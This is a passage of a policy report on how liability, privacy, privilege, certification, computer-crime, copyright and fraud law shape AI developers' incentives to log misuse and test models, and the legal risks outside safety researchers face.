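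The most useful predictions are ones that would probably be false if the incentive didn't matter. Evaluators use this idea in process tracing, a method for working out what caused an outcome in a single case. According to the World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, the method begins with a detailed theory of how the cause led to the outcome. Process tracing suits AI because only a few companies train the most capable models, too few for statistics to mean much.

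*Magenta Book Annex A* describes three kinds of evidence for process tracing. Suppose an auditor suspects that a privacy law made a company keep its logs for less time. The timing of the change provides a "hoop test". If the company made the change two years before anyone proposed the law, the theory is almost certainly wrong. If the change came afterwards, the theory remains possible but gains little support, since many other things also happened afterwards. An internal memo ordering the change because of the law would be a "smoking gun", meaning evidence that would be hard to explain if the theory were false. A press release about the company's respect for privacy would be a "straw in the wind", meaning evidence that only slightly favours one side.

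Evaluators sometimes put numbers on such evidence. Suppose the auditor thinks at first that there is a 40 percent chance the law caused the change. She estimates that she would find such a memo half the time if it did, and 5 percent of the time if it did not. By Bayes' theorem, finding the memo raises the probability to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.2 / 0.23, or about 87 percent.

Not finding it lowers the probability only to about 26 percent, because companies often decide such things without writing them down. The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates, which here are guesses. Its main use is to make the auditor state how surprising each piece of evidence would be if she were wrong.

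### Testing the prediction

If a duty begins at a certain size, the simplest test is to count how many companies are just below it. Suppose a rule applies to companies with 50 or more employees. If about 30 companies have each size from 44 to 48, but 60 have 49 employees and only 10 have 50, some companies are almost certainly avoiding the rule. They may have stopped hiring, or hired contractors who don't count as employees, but the count doesn't show how they did it. It also can't show that anyone became less safe. The test needs a lot of companies, because two or three AI developers could be just below a threshold by chance.

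Clustering also affects regression discontinuity, a related method that compares those just above a cut-off with those just below it. *Magenta Book Annex A* traces the method to a 1960 study of a scholarship scheme, which compared the later results of students who had only just qualified and students who had only just missed out. The comparison worked because the two groups were otherwise much alike. If companies can choose which side of a cut-off to be on, those that stay below it may differ from those that cross it, and comparing them could be misleading.

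Another test compares how companies covered by a rule changed after it took effect with how other companies changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have continued to change in parallel without the rule. It can measure how much companies responded, which the other tests mostly can't.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used it to study the GDPR. They had seven years of monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider, showing how much data its customers stored and how much computation they used. They compared firms operating only in the EU with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect in 2018, the EU firms were storing about 26 percent less data and using about 15 percent less computation than the comparison implied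 they would have without the regulation.

EU firms may still have stored more data than before. Suppose firms in both places began with 100 units of data, and two years later the American firms had 150 and the EU firms 111. The EU firms' storage would have grown, but it would be 26 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the American firms'.

Demirer and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop, and none of them explained it. They repeated the analysis without firms that used several cloud providers, in case EU firms had moved their data from one provider to another. They looked separately at start-ups, which tend to use only the cloud, in case firms had moved data to their own machines. They also checked whether cloud prices had changed differently in the two places, and whether the result came only from websites adjusting to new rules on cookies.

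They also estimated something close to p. The firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data about 22 percent more expensive to hold, and about 28 percent more expensive for software firms. That increase includes the cost of better security and record-keeping as well as the risk of penalties. But data were a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by less than 1 percent.

This is strong evidence that a privacy law can change how much data companies keep, although the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It is not evidence that the GDPR reduced safety, because the records show the amount of data but not its content. The missing data could be old marketing lists, which the law's supporters would be glad to see deleted, or security logs, which they might want companies to keep. The study also left out multinational firms, which include most frontier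 developers.

When a rule covers everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to compare against. An evaluator can instead extend the trend from before the rule and measure how far later results depart from it, a method called interrupted time series analysis. This works badly if something else important changed at about the same time. That is usually the case in AI, because companies release new models every few months and the number of users changes quickly.

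A company's documents can show why it made a decision, which statistics rarely can. In privacy law, the reasons may already be written down. *Retention*, a page of advice from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to document how long they keep each type of personal information and why. Earlier versions of that record can show when a limit changed. But a reason written for a regulator may not be the real one, and the most revealing documents are often letters between the company and its lawyers, which the company can usually keep confidential.

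Interviews with company lawyers are the best way to learn what they think a rule requires. They are less reliable for predicting what the company would do if the rule changed, because lawyers have a reason to exaggerate if they expect their answers to be used to argue for weaker regulation. It helps to ask about the last real decision before naming the suspected rule, and to put the same questions to the engineers. *Magenta Book Annex A* describes bringing in "critical friends" who argue for other plausible causes, so that interviewers don't hear only what they expect. If the question is why logs were deleted, one critical friend might argue that the company just wanted to save on storage, and another that it wanted to have less to hand over in lawsuits, though several explanations can be true at once.

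### Choosing a repair

There are at least six ways to correct a perverse incentive, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Repair | What it does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains what the existing law already allows | Courts need not follow it, so cautious lawyers may ignore it |
| Safe harbour | Protects those who meet stated conditions | Companies do the minimum needed to qualify and then stop |
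| Exemption | Removes one activity from the rule | Companies relabel other activities to fit |
| Changed trigger | Moves the point at which a duty begins | Avoidance moves to the new boundary |
| Expiry date | Ends the rule unless legislators renew it | Legislators renew it without checking it, or let a useful rule lapse |
| Repeal | Removes the rule | People lose the protection it gave them |

Guidance is usually the cheapest and quickest fix, but it reduces only the part of p that comes from misunderstanding. A safe harbour can reduce a real penalty, as the woodpecker programme did for landowners, but its conditions are hard to set. If they are too easy, companies get protection for safety work of little value, and if they are too demanding, few companies will apply.

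An exemption works best when an outsider can easily tell whether an activity qualifies. "Logs that only the security team can open" is fairly easy to check, but "data held for safety purposes" could cover almost anything. Changing what triggers a duty makes sense when the old trigger has little to do with the danger. Avoidance would be less attractive if the new trigger were hard to change without also reducing the danger.

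An expiry date forces a decision about whether to renew a rule, though it doesn't remove an unsafe incentive by itself. The *Magenta Book* says evaluation evidence is needed for regulations with a "sunset" clause or a duty to review, and official review programmes often rely on such dates. But a company may put off complying with a rule it expects to lapse soon.

*Magenta Book Annex A* recommends comparing options by measuring the costs and benefits of each against what would happen without it. Evaluators should also describe effects they can't express in money, such as the loss of privacy when a stranger reads a private conversation, and consider who bears them. The European Commission toolbox covers both cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several scales without converting everything into money.

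### An invented example: deleting logs after 30 days

The company, figures and evidence in this example are invented, but the privacy law is real. A company runs a chatbot in Europe, where people have a million conversations with it every day. To satisfy privacy law, the company deletes each conversation after 30 days. Every year it confirms 200 cases of serious misuse, such as fraud or writing malicious software. It discovers 80 within 30 days of the conversation, 90 between 31 and 90 days, and 30 later but within two years. So in 120 cases, the company has already deleted the conversation when it discovers the misuse.

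The safety goal (step 1) is that when the company discovers misuse, it can retrieve the conversation and look for connected accounts. It can currently do this in 40 percent of cases. The main decision (step 2) is what to record and for how long. The decision to share also matters, because the company can't pass on attack details it no longer has. The relevant rules (step 3) are the limit on storing personal data, the law on compensating people whose data are stolen, and contracts in which the company promised some business customers that it would delete their data.

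For step 4, suppose that keeping logs for 90 days would save $200,000 a year in expected liability and bring in $100,000 from customers who value the protection. Keeping them that long would cost $150,000. The company's lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance each year of a $10 million privacy fine, so they put p at $500,000. The total cost of $650,000 exceeds the $300,000 benefit, so the company keeps deleting logs after 30 days.

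If the company adopted the 30-day limit because of the privacy rule (step 5), it probably keeps logs longer where the rule does not apply. If it adopted the limit because of storage costs, it probably deletes logs on the same schedule everywhere.

The auditor finds (step 6) that the company kept logs for 180 days before the rule took effect and still does in a country without a similar rule. Storage costs about the same in both countries, and the contracts with business customers apply in both, so neither can explain the difference. The company's retention schedule lists the privacy rule as the reason for the limit. In interviews, its lawyers say that no regulator told them to use 30 days. They chose the figure because a competitor used it and had never been fined.

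The law does not require 30 days. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the storage-limitation principle, lets an organisation keep data that identify people "for no longer than is necessary for the purposes" for which it uses them. Britain kept this wording after leaving the EU, and the ICO's guidance says the law sets no specific time limits. The organisation has to choose a period and justify it. A bank, for example, may need to keep video from a cash machine for several weeks, because a customer may not notice a fraud until the bank statement arrives. A pub would usually need its video for much less time, because people notice trouble in a pub quickly. The guidance has been under review since Britain changed its data law in 2025, but the ICO's *Data storage advice* also tells businesses there are no set limits.

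The chatbot company could make the bank's argument with its own figures, since it discovers 90 of its 200 cases between the second and third month. But it couldn't justify keeping everything forever, because the ICO does not accept keeping data "just in case". Replacing names with codes would not avoid the rule if someone could still work out who the users were.

The lawyers have some reason to be cautious, though. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, call for limiting storage to "a strict minimum". They recognise network security and fraud prevention as legitimate reasons to use personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary, and they define network security as protecting systems and data from accidents and attacks. A user who asks a chatbot how to make a poison is not attacking the company's network or committing fraud, so the company would have to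 argue more generally that its interest in stopping him outweighs the privacy of its other users. That argument is easier to make for suspicious conversations than for all conversations.

The law's research exception would not solve the problem. An organisation may keep personal data indefinitely for scientific research, but the ICO says that research must then be the only purpose for keeping it, and that the organisation can't later use the data for decisions about particular people. The company could use such an archive to study patterns of misuse, but not to ban anyone.

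France's privacy regulator, CNIL, has published an example of more specific guidance. Its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) recommends keeping logs of who opened or changed personal data for six months to one year, storing them apart from the main system, and giving access only to those who strictly need it. The recommendation isn't binding, but it gives a cautious lawyer a specific retention period to cite. CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* reports that most responses to its consultation on the draft came from data protection and security officers, who would have to apply it.

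The French recommendation supports the chatbot company only by analogy, because it concerns records of what authorised users do inside a system, not what customers write to a chatbot. CNIL also recommends that if an organisation deletes its main data in less than six months, it should leave personal data from the main system out of the logs and keep only coded identifiers. Copying every full conversation into a 90-day log would go against that advice.

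For step 7, the auditor compares three repairs. The first is to repeal the storage limit, after which the company would keep everything for two years. The second is to exempt a restricted security log, which would hold conversations from day 31 to day 90 and which only ten security staff could open. The third is to issue official guidance explaining that the law already allows such a log. Suppose outside lawyers think a properly restricted log carries only a 1 percent chance of the $10 million fine. If guidance persuaded the company of this, p would fall to $100,000, and the company would compare $300,000 with $250,000 and create the log. The auditor guesses that guidance has a 70 percent chance of persuading the company.

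One simple measure of the privacy risk is the number of conversations the company holds at any time, since a thief could steal them all at once.

| Option | Conversations held | Misuse cases with a log, out of 200 | Extra conversations held per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 30 days, as now | 30 million | 80 | – |
| Guidance, with a 70 percent chance of success | 72 million on average | 143 on average | about 670,000 |
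| Restricted 90-day log | 90 million | 170 | about 670,000 |
| Repeal, with logs kept for two years | 730 million | 200 | about 5.8 million |

Repeal recovers the most cases but does by far the most harm to privacy. Compared with the 90-day log, it recovers 30 more cases by holding 640 million more conversations, or about 21 million per extra case. The table leaves out most of the harm, because the storage limit also protects people from every other organisation that holds their data. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that the GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. Repealing part of it to fix the logs of a few AI companies would be hard to defend.

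Guidance and the exemption reduce privacy by the same amount for each extra case, because both lead to the same log. The exemption is more certain to work, but legislators might take years to pass it, and other companies might stretch it to cover data they want for advertising. Guidance could appear within months. Its main risk is that some companies would ignore it while others would treat 90 days as a standard allowance, even if they discovered all their misuse in the first week.

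A narrower log would be better than any of the three. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1 percent of conversations as suspicious and catches 60 of the 90 cases that come to light in the second and third months. Keeping only the flagged conversations for the extra 60 days would mean holding 600,000 more conversations, or 10,000 for each extra case. The company would miss the other 30 cases and would keep some innocent conversations, but the log would be much easier to justify as strictly necessary.

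The auditor would therefore recommend guidance that describes the narrower log, and would count the traceable cases again a year later. If the company was still deleting everything after 30 days, either the guidance had not reassured its lawyers or something else was causing the deletions. More interviews could help determine which. If the lawyers still feared a fine, the next fix to try would be a written exemption.

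## Does the law discourage testing AI systems for dangers?

Developers should test their models for serious dangers before release, write down what they find and fix what they can. Outsiders should be able to test a released model and publish the results. Liability law mainly affects developers' own tests, and it can reward a developer for testing but also penalise it for having the results on file. Outsiders face more risk from computer-crime law, copyright law, fraud law and the contracts that companies impose on their users.

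### What a developer pays for knowing

To win a negligence suit, a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Reasonable care covers dangers the defendant should have discovered as well as those it knew about, so a developer that never tested its model can still lose. But the victim then has to show that a reasonable developer would have run a test that would have found the flaw, which is much harder than producing an email in which an engineer describes the flaw.

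Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful and didn't know about the danger. American courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives, and a version of it to defective products.

Knowledge of a danger can still affect the amount of damages, because a court may add punitive damages to punish a defendant who acted recklessly or maliciously. Selling a product despite a known danger is a typical reason to award them.

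Plaintiffs usually learn what a company knew through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's relevant documents. Legal privilege is the main exception. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity covers material someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to a consultant the lawyer hires. According to a 2025 article in the legal journal The Circuit Rider, most courts ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, while a minority require only that it was one significant purpose. A developer tests a model largely to decide whether to release it, which is a business purpose, so privilege may not protect the results.

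A California law listed in *New Laws 2026*, a digest of the state's legislation, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim may still have to prove that the company was careless and show which company in the supply chain should have tested the system.

### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. (All figures here are invented.) The flaw, if present, has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million. A $1 million test always finds the flaw, and fixing it costs $20 million. A developer that tests and fixes any flaw it finds spends an average of $1 million plus 10 percent of $20 million, or $3 million. Society gains from this because $3 million prevents $5 million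 of expected harm. Whether the developer gains depends on the liability rule.

| What the developer must pay for | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from dangers it knew about | $0 | $3 million |
| All harm its model causes | $5 million | $3 million |
| Harm it would have prevented by testing | $5 million | $3 million |

A developer that is liable only for dangers it knew about saves $3 million by not testing, and the public bears the risk. Under either of the other rules, the developer saves $2 million by testing. The rule about known dangers does encourage developers to fix the flaws they find, because a developer that knew about the flaw would face an expected liability of $50 million, well above the cost of the fix. But the prospect of that liability also discourages developers from testing for flaws.

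Few liability rules depend only on what the defendant knew. Under one traditional rule of this kind, a homeowner in many American states had to warn a dinner guest about a rotten step he knew of, but had no duty to inspect his steps. Ordinary negligence law is closer to the last row of the table, which assumes that victims can always prove the developer should have tested. If they could prove it only half the time, not testing would cost the developer $2.5 million, and it would skip the test. With these figures, testing would save the developer money only if victims succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

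Strict liability avoids that problem of proof, but punitive damages can create another one. Suppose the fix only reduces the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent. A developer that pays for all harm would expect to spend $3 million on testing and fixing and $1 million on liability, for a total of $4 million, compared with $5 million if it doesn't test. But if the disaster happens anyway, the victims will find a report showing that the developer knew about the flaw and released the model. If the jury triples the award because of the report, the expected liability after testing rises to $3 million and the total to $6 million. Not testing is then cheaper for the developer, even though testing would still leave society better off.

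This result depends on how juries treat ignorance. If they also tripled awards against developers that deliberately avoided testing, not testing would cost $15 million.

### What lawyers do after a data breach

Cybersecurity offers some evidence on how lawyers respond to this kind of exposure. When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires investigators to find out how they got in. Lawyers often run the whole response, partly because the findings may be privileged if the investigators work for a lawyer.

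For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods spent 2020 to 2022 interviewing 69 people involved in responding to cybersecurity incidents, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

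When lawyers did want a report, they helped write it. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and refused to share written findings with insurers, regulators and the police.

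Several lawyers were especially unlikely to request a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the breaches most useful to study may be the least documented.

Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report that it had tried to keep privileged. One lawyer said he obtained written reports about 75 percent of the time before that ruling and at most 25 percent of the time afterwards. His account is close to "smoking gun" evidence in process tracing, at least for his own case, because he changed his practice and named the ruling as the cause. But it relies on his memory and his honesty about his motives.

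Some interviewees gave another explanation. Law firms that handle thousands of breaches a year at low hourly rates follow a fixed routine that produces little paperwork. Critics said these firms exaggerate the importance of privilege to stay in charge. If the critics are right, clearer privilege rules might change less than the lawyers' complaints suggest.

Schwarcz and colleagues contacted all ten law firms on more than two cyber insurers' lists of approved lawyers, and interviewed lawyers from 70 percent of them. They didn't record the interviews, because participants were uncomfortable with it, but one author took notes and participants were later asked to check a summary of the findings. They acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also left out companies' in-house lawyers and did not measure whether companies without a report later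 suffered more attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that lawyers keep findings off paper, but weaker evidence that this makes companies less secure.

The same claim about AI companies rests on analogy rather than on interviews like these. There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. Investigators examine a breach after it has harmed people, while a developer needs its test results to decide whether to release a model. New York will also require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a lawyer can't cancel those. A lawyer could still shape how engineers describe a danger, or advise against a test that the law doesn't clearly require.

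To fix the problem in cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues would make the material from a breach investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis about what happened. For AI, this could mean that engineers' debates about a test stay private while the regulator gets the results. Without the required disclosure, confidentiality would help careless companies hide their mistakes from the people they harmed. Congress has already removed one smaller obstacle. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure keep any privilege covering the information they give the government when they report a cyberattack.

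### The case for more liability

A developer that never had to pay for harm would have little financial reason to test, no matter how well the law protected its documents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developers should be strictly liable for harms that arise from the distinctive dangers of AI. A developer that releases a risky model keeps the profit but imposes much of the risk on other people. Strict liability would give developers a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and they usually know more about their models than a regulator does.

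Ordinary liability does little to deter a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. If the developer in the example had only $500 million to lose, its expected liability for not testing would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million, and it would skip the $3 million test and fix. Weil proposes increasing the damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 100 small accidents for every $100 billion catastrophe. No company could pay for the catastrophe, but an extra $1 billion in damages for each small accident would total the same amount.

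Weil would allow these punitive damages without proof of recklessness, so a developer couldn't avoid them by staying ignorant. But a jury estimating the risk would still want to see the developer's test results. The proposal also depends on courts punishing companies for disasters that didn't happen, which courts might be unwilling to do. Heavy liability can also drive companies out of a market instead of making them safer, as it may have done with some vaccine makers.

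Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes the same, arguing that insurers would assess risks seriously because their own money would be at stake. According to the cybersecurity interviews, though, insurers often paid for much of the response to a breach, but lawyers kept the written findings from them because sharing a document might end its privilege. This made it harder for insurers to learn which protections worked. An AI insurer would need a right to see test results, and the developer would need an assurance that sharing them wouldn't also make them available to plaintiffs.

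### How pilots report their own mistakes

US aviation regulators found a way to learn about dangers without abandoning liability. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA, which has no such powers, runs it and removes names before sharing what it learns.

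A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the FAA hasn't found another violation in the past five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify. The FAA can still record the violation, and an injured passenger can still sue. The system therefore reduces the penalty for admitting to a near miss without reducing the penalties or liability for causing an accident.

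An AI version of aviation's reporting system could let developers report dangerous test results to a body with no power to punish them, in exchange for relief from minor regulatory penalties. It would probably work less well, though. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing the company's name might not hide which one sent the report. A developer may also worry more about lawsuits than about regulators' fines, and the aviation system doesn't protect anyone from lawsuits.

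A reporting system of this kind depends on people being willing to use it. Whistleblowing is another way for information to get out, and Connecticut's 2026 AI law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. That protection could help reveal a danger that engineers know about but their company has kept out of its written records.

### Certificates that count in court

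In 2026 Connecticut and California each passed a law that could reward developers for letting outsiders assess their models. If a developer is later sued, it can use the assessment in its defence.

The Connecticut scheme, in section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), is a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five private organisations to verify AI models. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. A developer can use the verification as evidence only if a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risk the verifier checked. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. These provisions don't cover developers that behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored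 a correction the verifier required.

California's governor signed the state's version, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

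The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have benefited developers much more by giving them civil immunity for harm from certified models.

The amount of protection a certificate gives can affect whether a developer chooses real testing. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is liable for all harm but can buy a superficial certificate for $500,000, and the certifier misses the flaw. If the certificate gives full immunity, the developer pays only $500,000, while the public still faces $5 million of expected harm. If the certificate reduces the developer's expected liability by 20 percent, the developer's total expected cost is $4.5 million, so the real test and fix is still cheaper at $3 million. With these figures, the superficial certificate becomes the cheaper option once it removes more than half of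 the liability.

By that measure, the enacted laws are unlikely to backfire, but they may do very little. Even without them, a developer could probably have told a court about a good audit to help show that it had taken reasonable care. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from Connecticut's main business lobby, the CBIA, criticizes the pilot for offering no "true legal safe harbor".

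Neither scheme expressly keeps a bad assessment from plaintiffs. A developer that fails may therefore have paid for evidence that plaintiffs can use against it in court. Since both schemes are voluntary, developers that expect to pass have more reason to join than those with the most to hide.

Both state schemes share a weakness of the Illinois audit, because developers choose and pay the organisations that assess them. AI Frontiers makes this objection to both schemes and to the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would make such assessments compulsory for the largest developers. Supporters reply that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would and can update their standards faster.

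Like Illinois, California bans payments that depend on the result. It also requires verifiers to be free from the developer's control, and a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues favour private auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but they take the conflict of interest seriously. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to use standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to wait before taking jobs at companies they audited. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a nonprofit body to audit the auditors.

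Connecticut can drop a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers some reason to be strict, but the penalty applies only after someone has been hurt. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and if no serious accident has happened by then, it will be difficult to tell which verifiers were strict and which were just lucky.

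Mandatory assessments would at least stop the worst developers from opting out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, now supports requiring them. In 2024 the company wanted industry, government and researchers to experiment with outside testing first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the power to block models that fail.

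### Testing without the developer's permission

The state schemes reward developers for hiring assessors, but many outside researchers test models without an invitation. The best-known legal risk for them is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. It allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Someone who signs up for a chatbot and tries to make it give dangerous advice has permission to use it, but probably not in that way.

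*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in ways its terms of service forbid could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Appeals courts disagreed about how to interpret the act, so the risk depended on where the case was heard.

The legal risk has shrunk since then. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

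The department can withdraw that policy without asking Congress, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot's tendency to give harmful answers to racist or suicidal users. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore broadens the department's definition of good-faith research to cover what the paper calls safety research.

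Copyright law creates a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. It has exceptions for security testing and encryption research, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI.

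In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own online services, including their power to suspend accounts, so an exemption would have changed little. The refusal didn't make AI research illegal, but it left researchers without a clear answer about which safeguards count as locks. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

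### Account suspensions and the proposed safe harbour

If the Copyright Office was right, companies' terms of use matter more than section 1201. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the leading ones prohibited much of the research that outsiders use to find dangers, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue the researcher for breaking these rules. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved.

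In one reported case, an artist found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney banned particular credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

Some companies had already promised not to take action against researchers, but mostly for traditional security work, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

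Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, such as protecting users' privacy and usually keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would let them appeal if it did so by mistake. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approved.

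Criminals might claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, which protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether someone asking about pathogens is a scientist or a terrorist. Approval through universities would help, but a stolen university account could be very useful to an attacker.

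A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution. A researcher who gets an image generator to produce illegal pictures may commit a crime even if the company welcomes the test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments issue guidelines or create their own safe harbours for such work.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, but left the limits unclear. The wider problem seems to remain, as Brundage and colleagues were still asking governments and developers in January 2026 to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They wanted to protect only people who follow established best practices, and to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody pays for harm.

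### When a test involves a lie

Fraud law can affect researchers even when computer-crime law doesn't. To find out whether a chatbot treats teenagers differently from adults, for example, a researcher may have to pretend to be a teenager.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler ran into this problem while planning a study of online age checks, which they describe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). They wanted participants to try to fool the systems with simple disguises and different identity cards. A legal clinic helped them design the study to avoid unauthorised access, but the study still required giving the systems false information.

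Federal wire fraud has four elements. The defendant must have deceived someone about something that mattered, intended to defraud, used interstate communications, and pursued a scheme that would have deprived the victim of money or property. Courts readily find interstate communications in online activity. The property element can be met even if a researcher takes no money, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can be property. A researcher who uses a false identity to learn how a company's model works might therefore be accused of taking the company's property.

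The researcher would have good defences. In a case about undercover journalists, a federal appeals court held that a plan to expose bad practices is not a fraudulent scheme. Another court recognised a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting" one's identity to websites for research. It is also unclear when tricking a computer counts as deceiving a person. But courts have ruled differently in the journalism cases, and a researcher may have to pay a lawyer to find out which ruling a court will follow.

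Xiao and colleagues base their warning on statutes and on cases about journalists, activists and people who collect data from websites, not on prosecutions of AI auditors. Their example of aggressive charging is the programmer Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors accused of wire fraud partly because he disguised his computer while downloading academic articles. They also worry that officials could use fraud law against research they dislike. In 2021 Missouri's governor threatened criminal action against someone who revealed that a state website was leaking private data.

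### How much research do people give up?

Legal risk discourages testing only if people know about it and change what they do. Xiao and colleagues note that many academics don't consider legal risk at all, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. Those researchers may be taking a legal risk, but it isn't deterring them. Outsiders have also published many studies of ways to defeat models' safeguards, so the fear of lawsuits clearly hasn't stopped all such research.

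The law may affect what outside researchers choose to study. According to Longpre and colleagues, much of the outside research in early 2024 concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers could download Llama 2 and test it on their own machines, where no company could suspend them. Some also chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones because they didn't know how a company would react. If that pattern is common, outsiders may be testing the models that are easiest to test rather than the ones that most need it. But researchers could also examine Llama 2's workings much more closely than those of a model they couldn't download, which would have attracted them even if every company had welcomed testing.

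These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As they point out, their sample leaves out people who gave up on such research or never started. Those are the people a chilling effect would have stopped, so the sample could understate the problem. But researchers campaigning for a safe harbour were also more likely than most to notice and remember suspensions.

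A better test would be a difference-in-differences comparison of companies that adopt a safe harbour and companies that don't. If fear of suspension was holding researchers back, they should start testing more dangerous behaviour in a company's models after it adopts one, and people who had avoided such work should begin doing it. OpenAI's policy change in 2024 could be used for this comparison, although new users and new models at a single company could produce the same pattern.

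## Do government purchasing rules penalise safety limits in AI models?

Testing for dangers does little good unless the developer acts on the results. A developer that finds its model dangerous or unreliable at some task can train the model to refuse that task, or make customers promise not to use the model for it. The safety goal is for developers to keep such limits for every customer until new tests show that they are no longer needed. Keeping them becomes expensive if a very large customer, such as the US federal government, refuses to buy models with limits.

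### How a contract can work like a regulation

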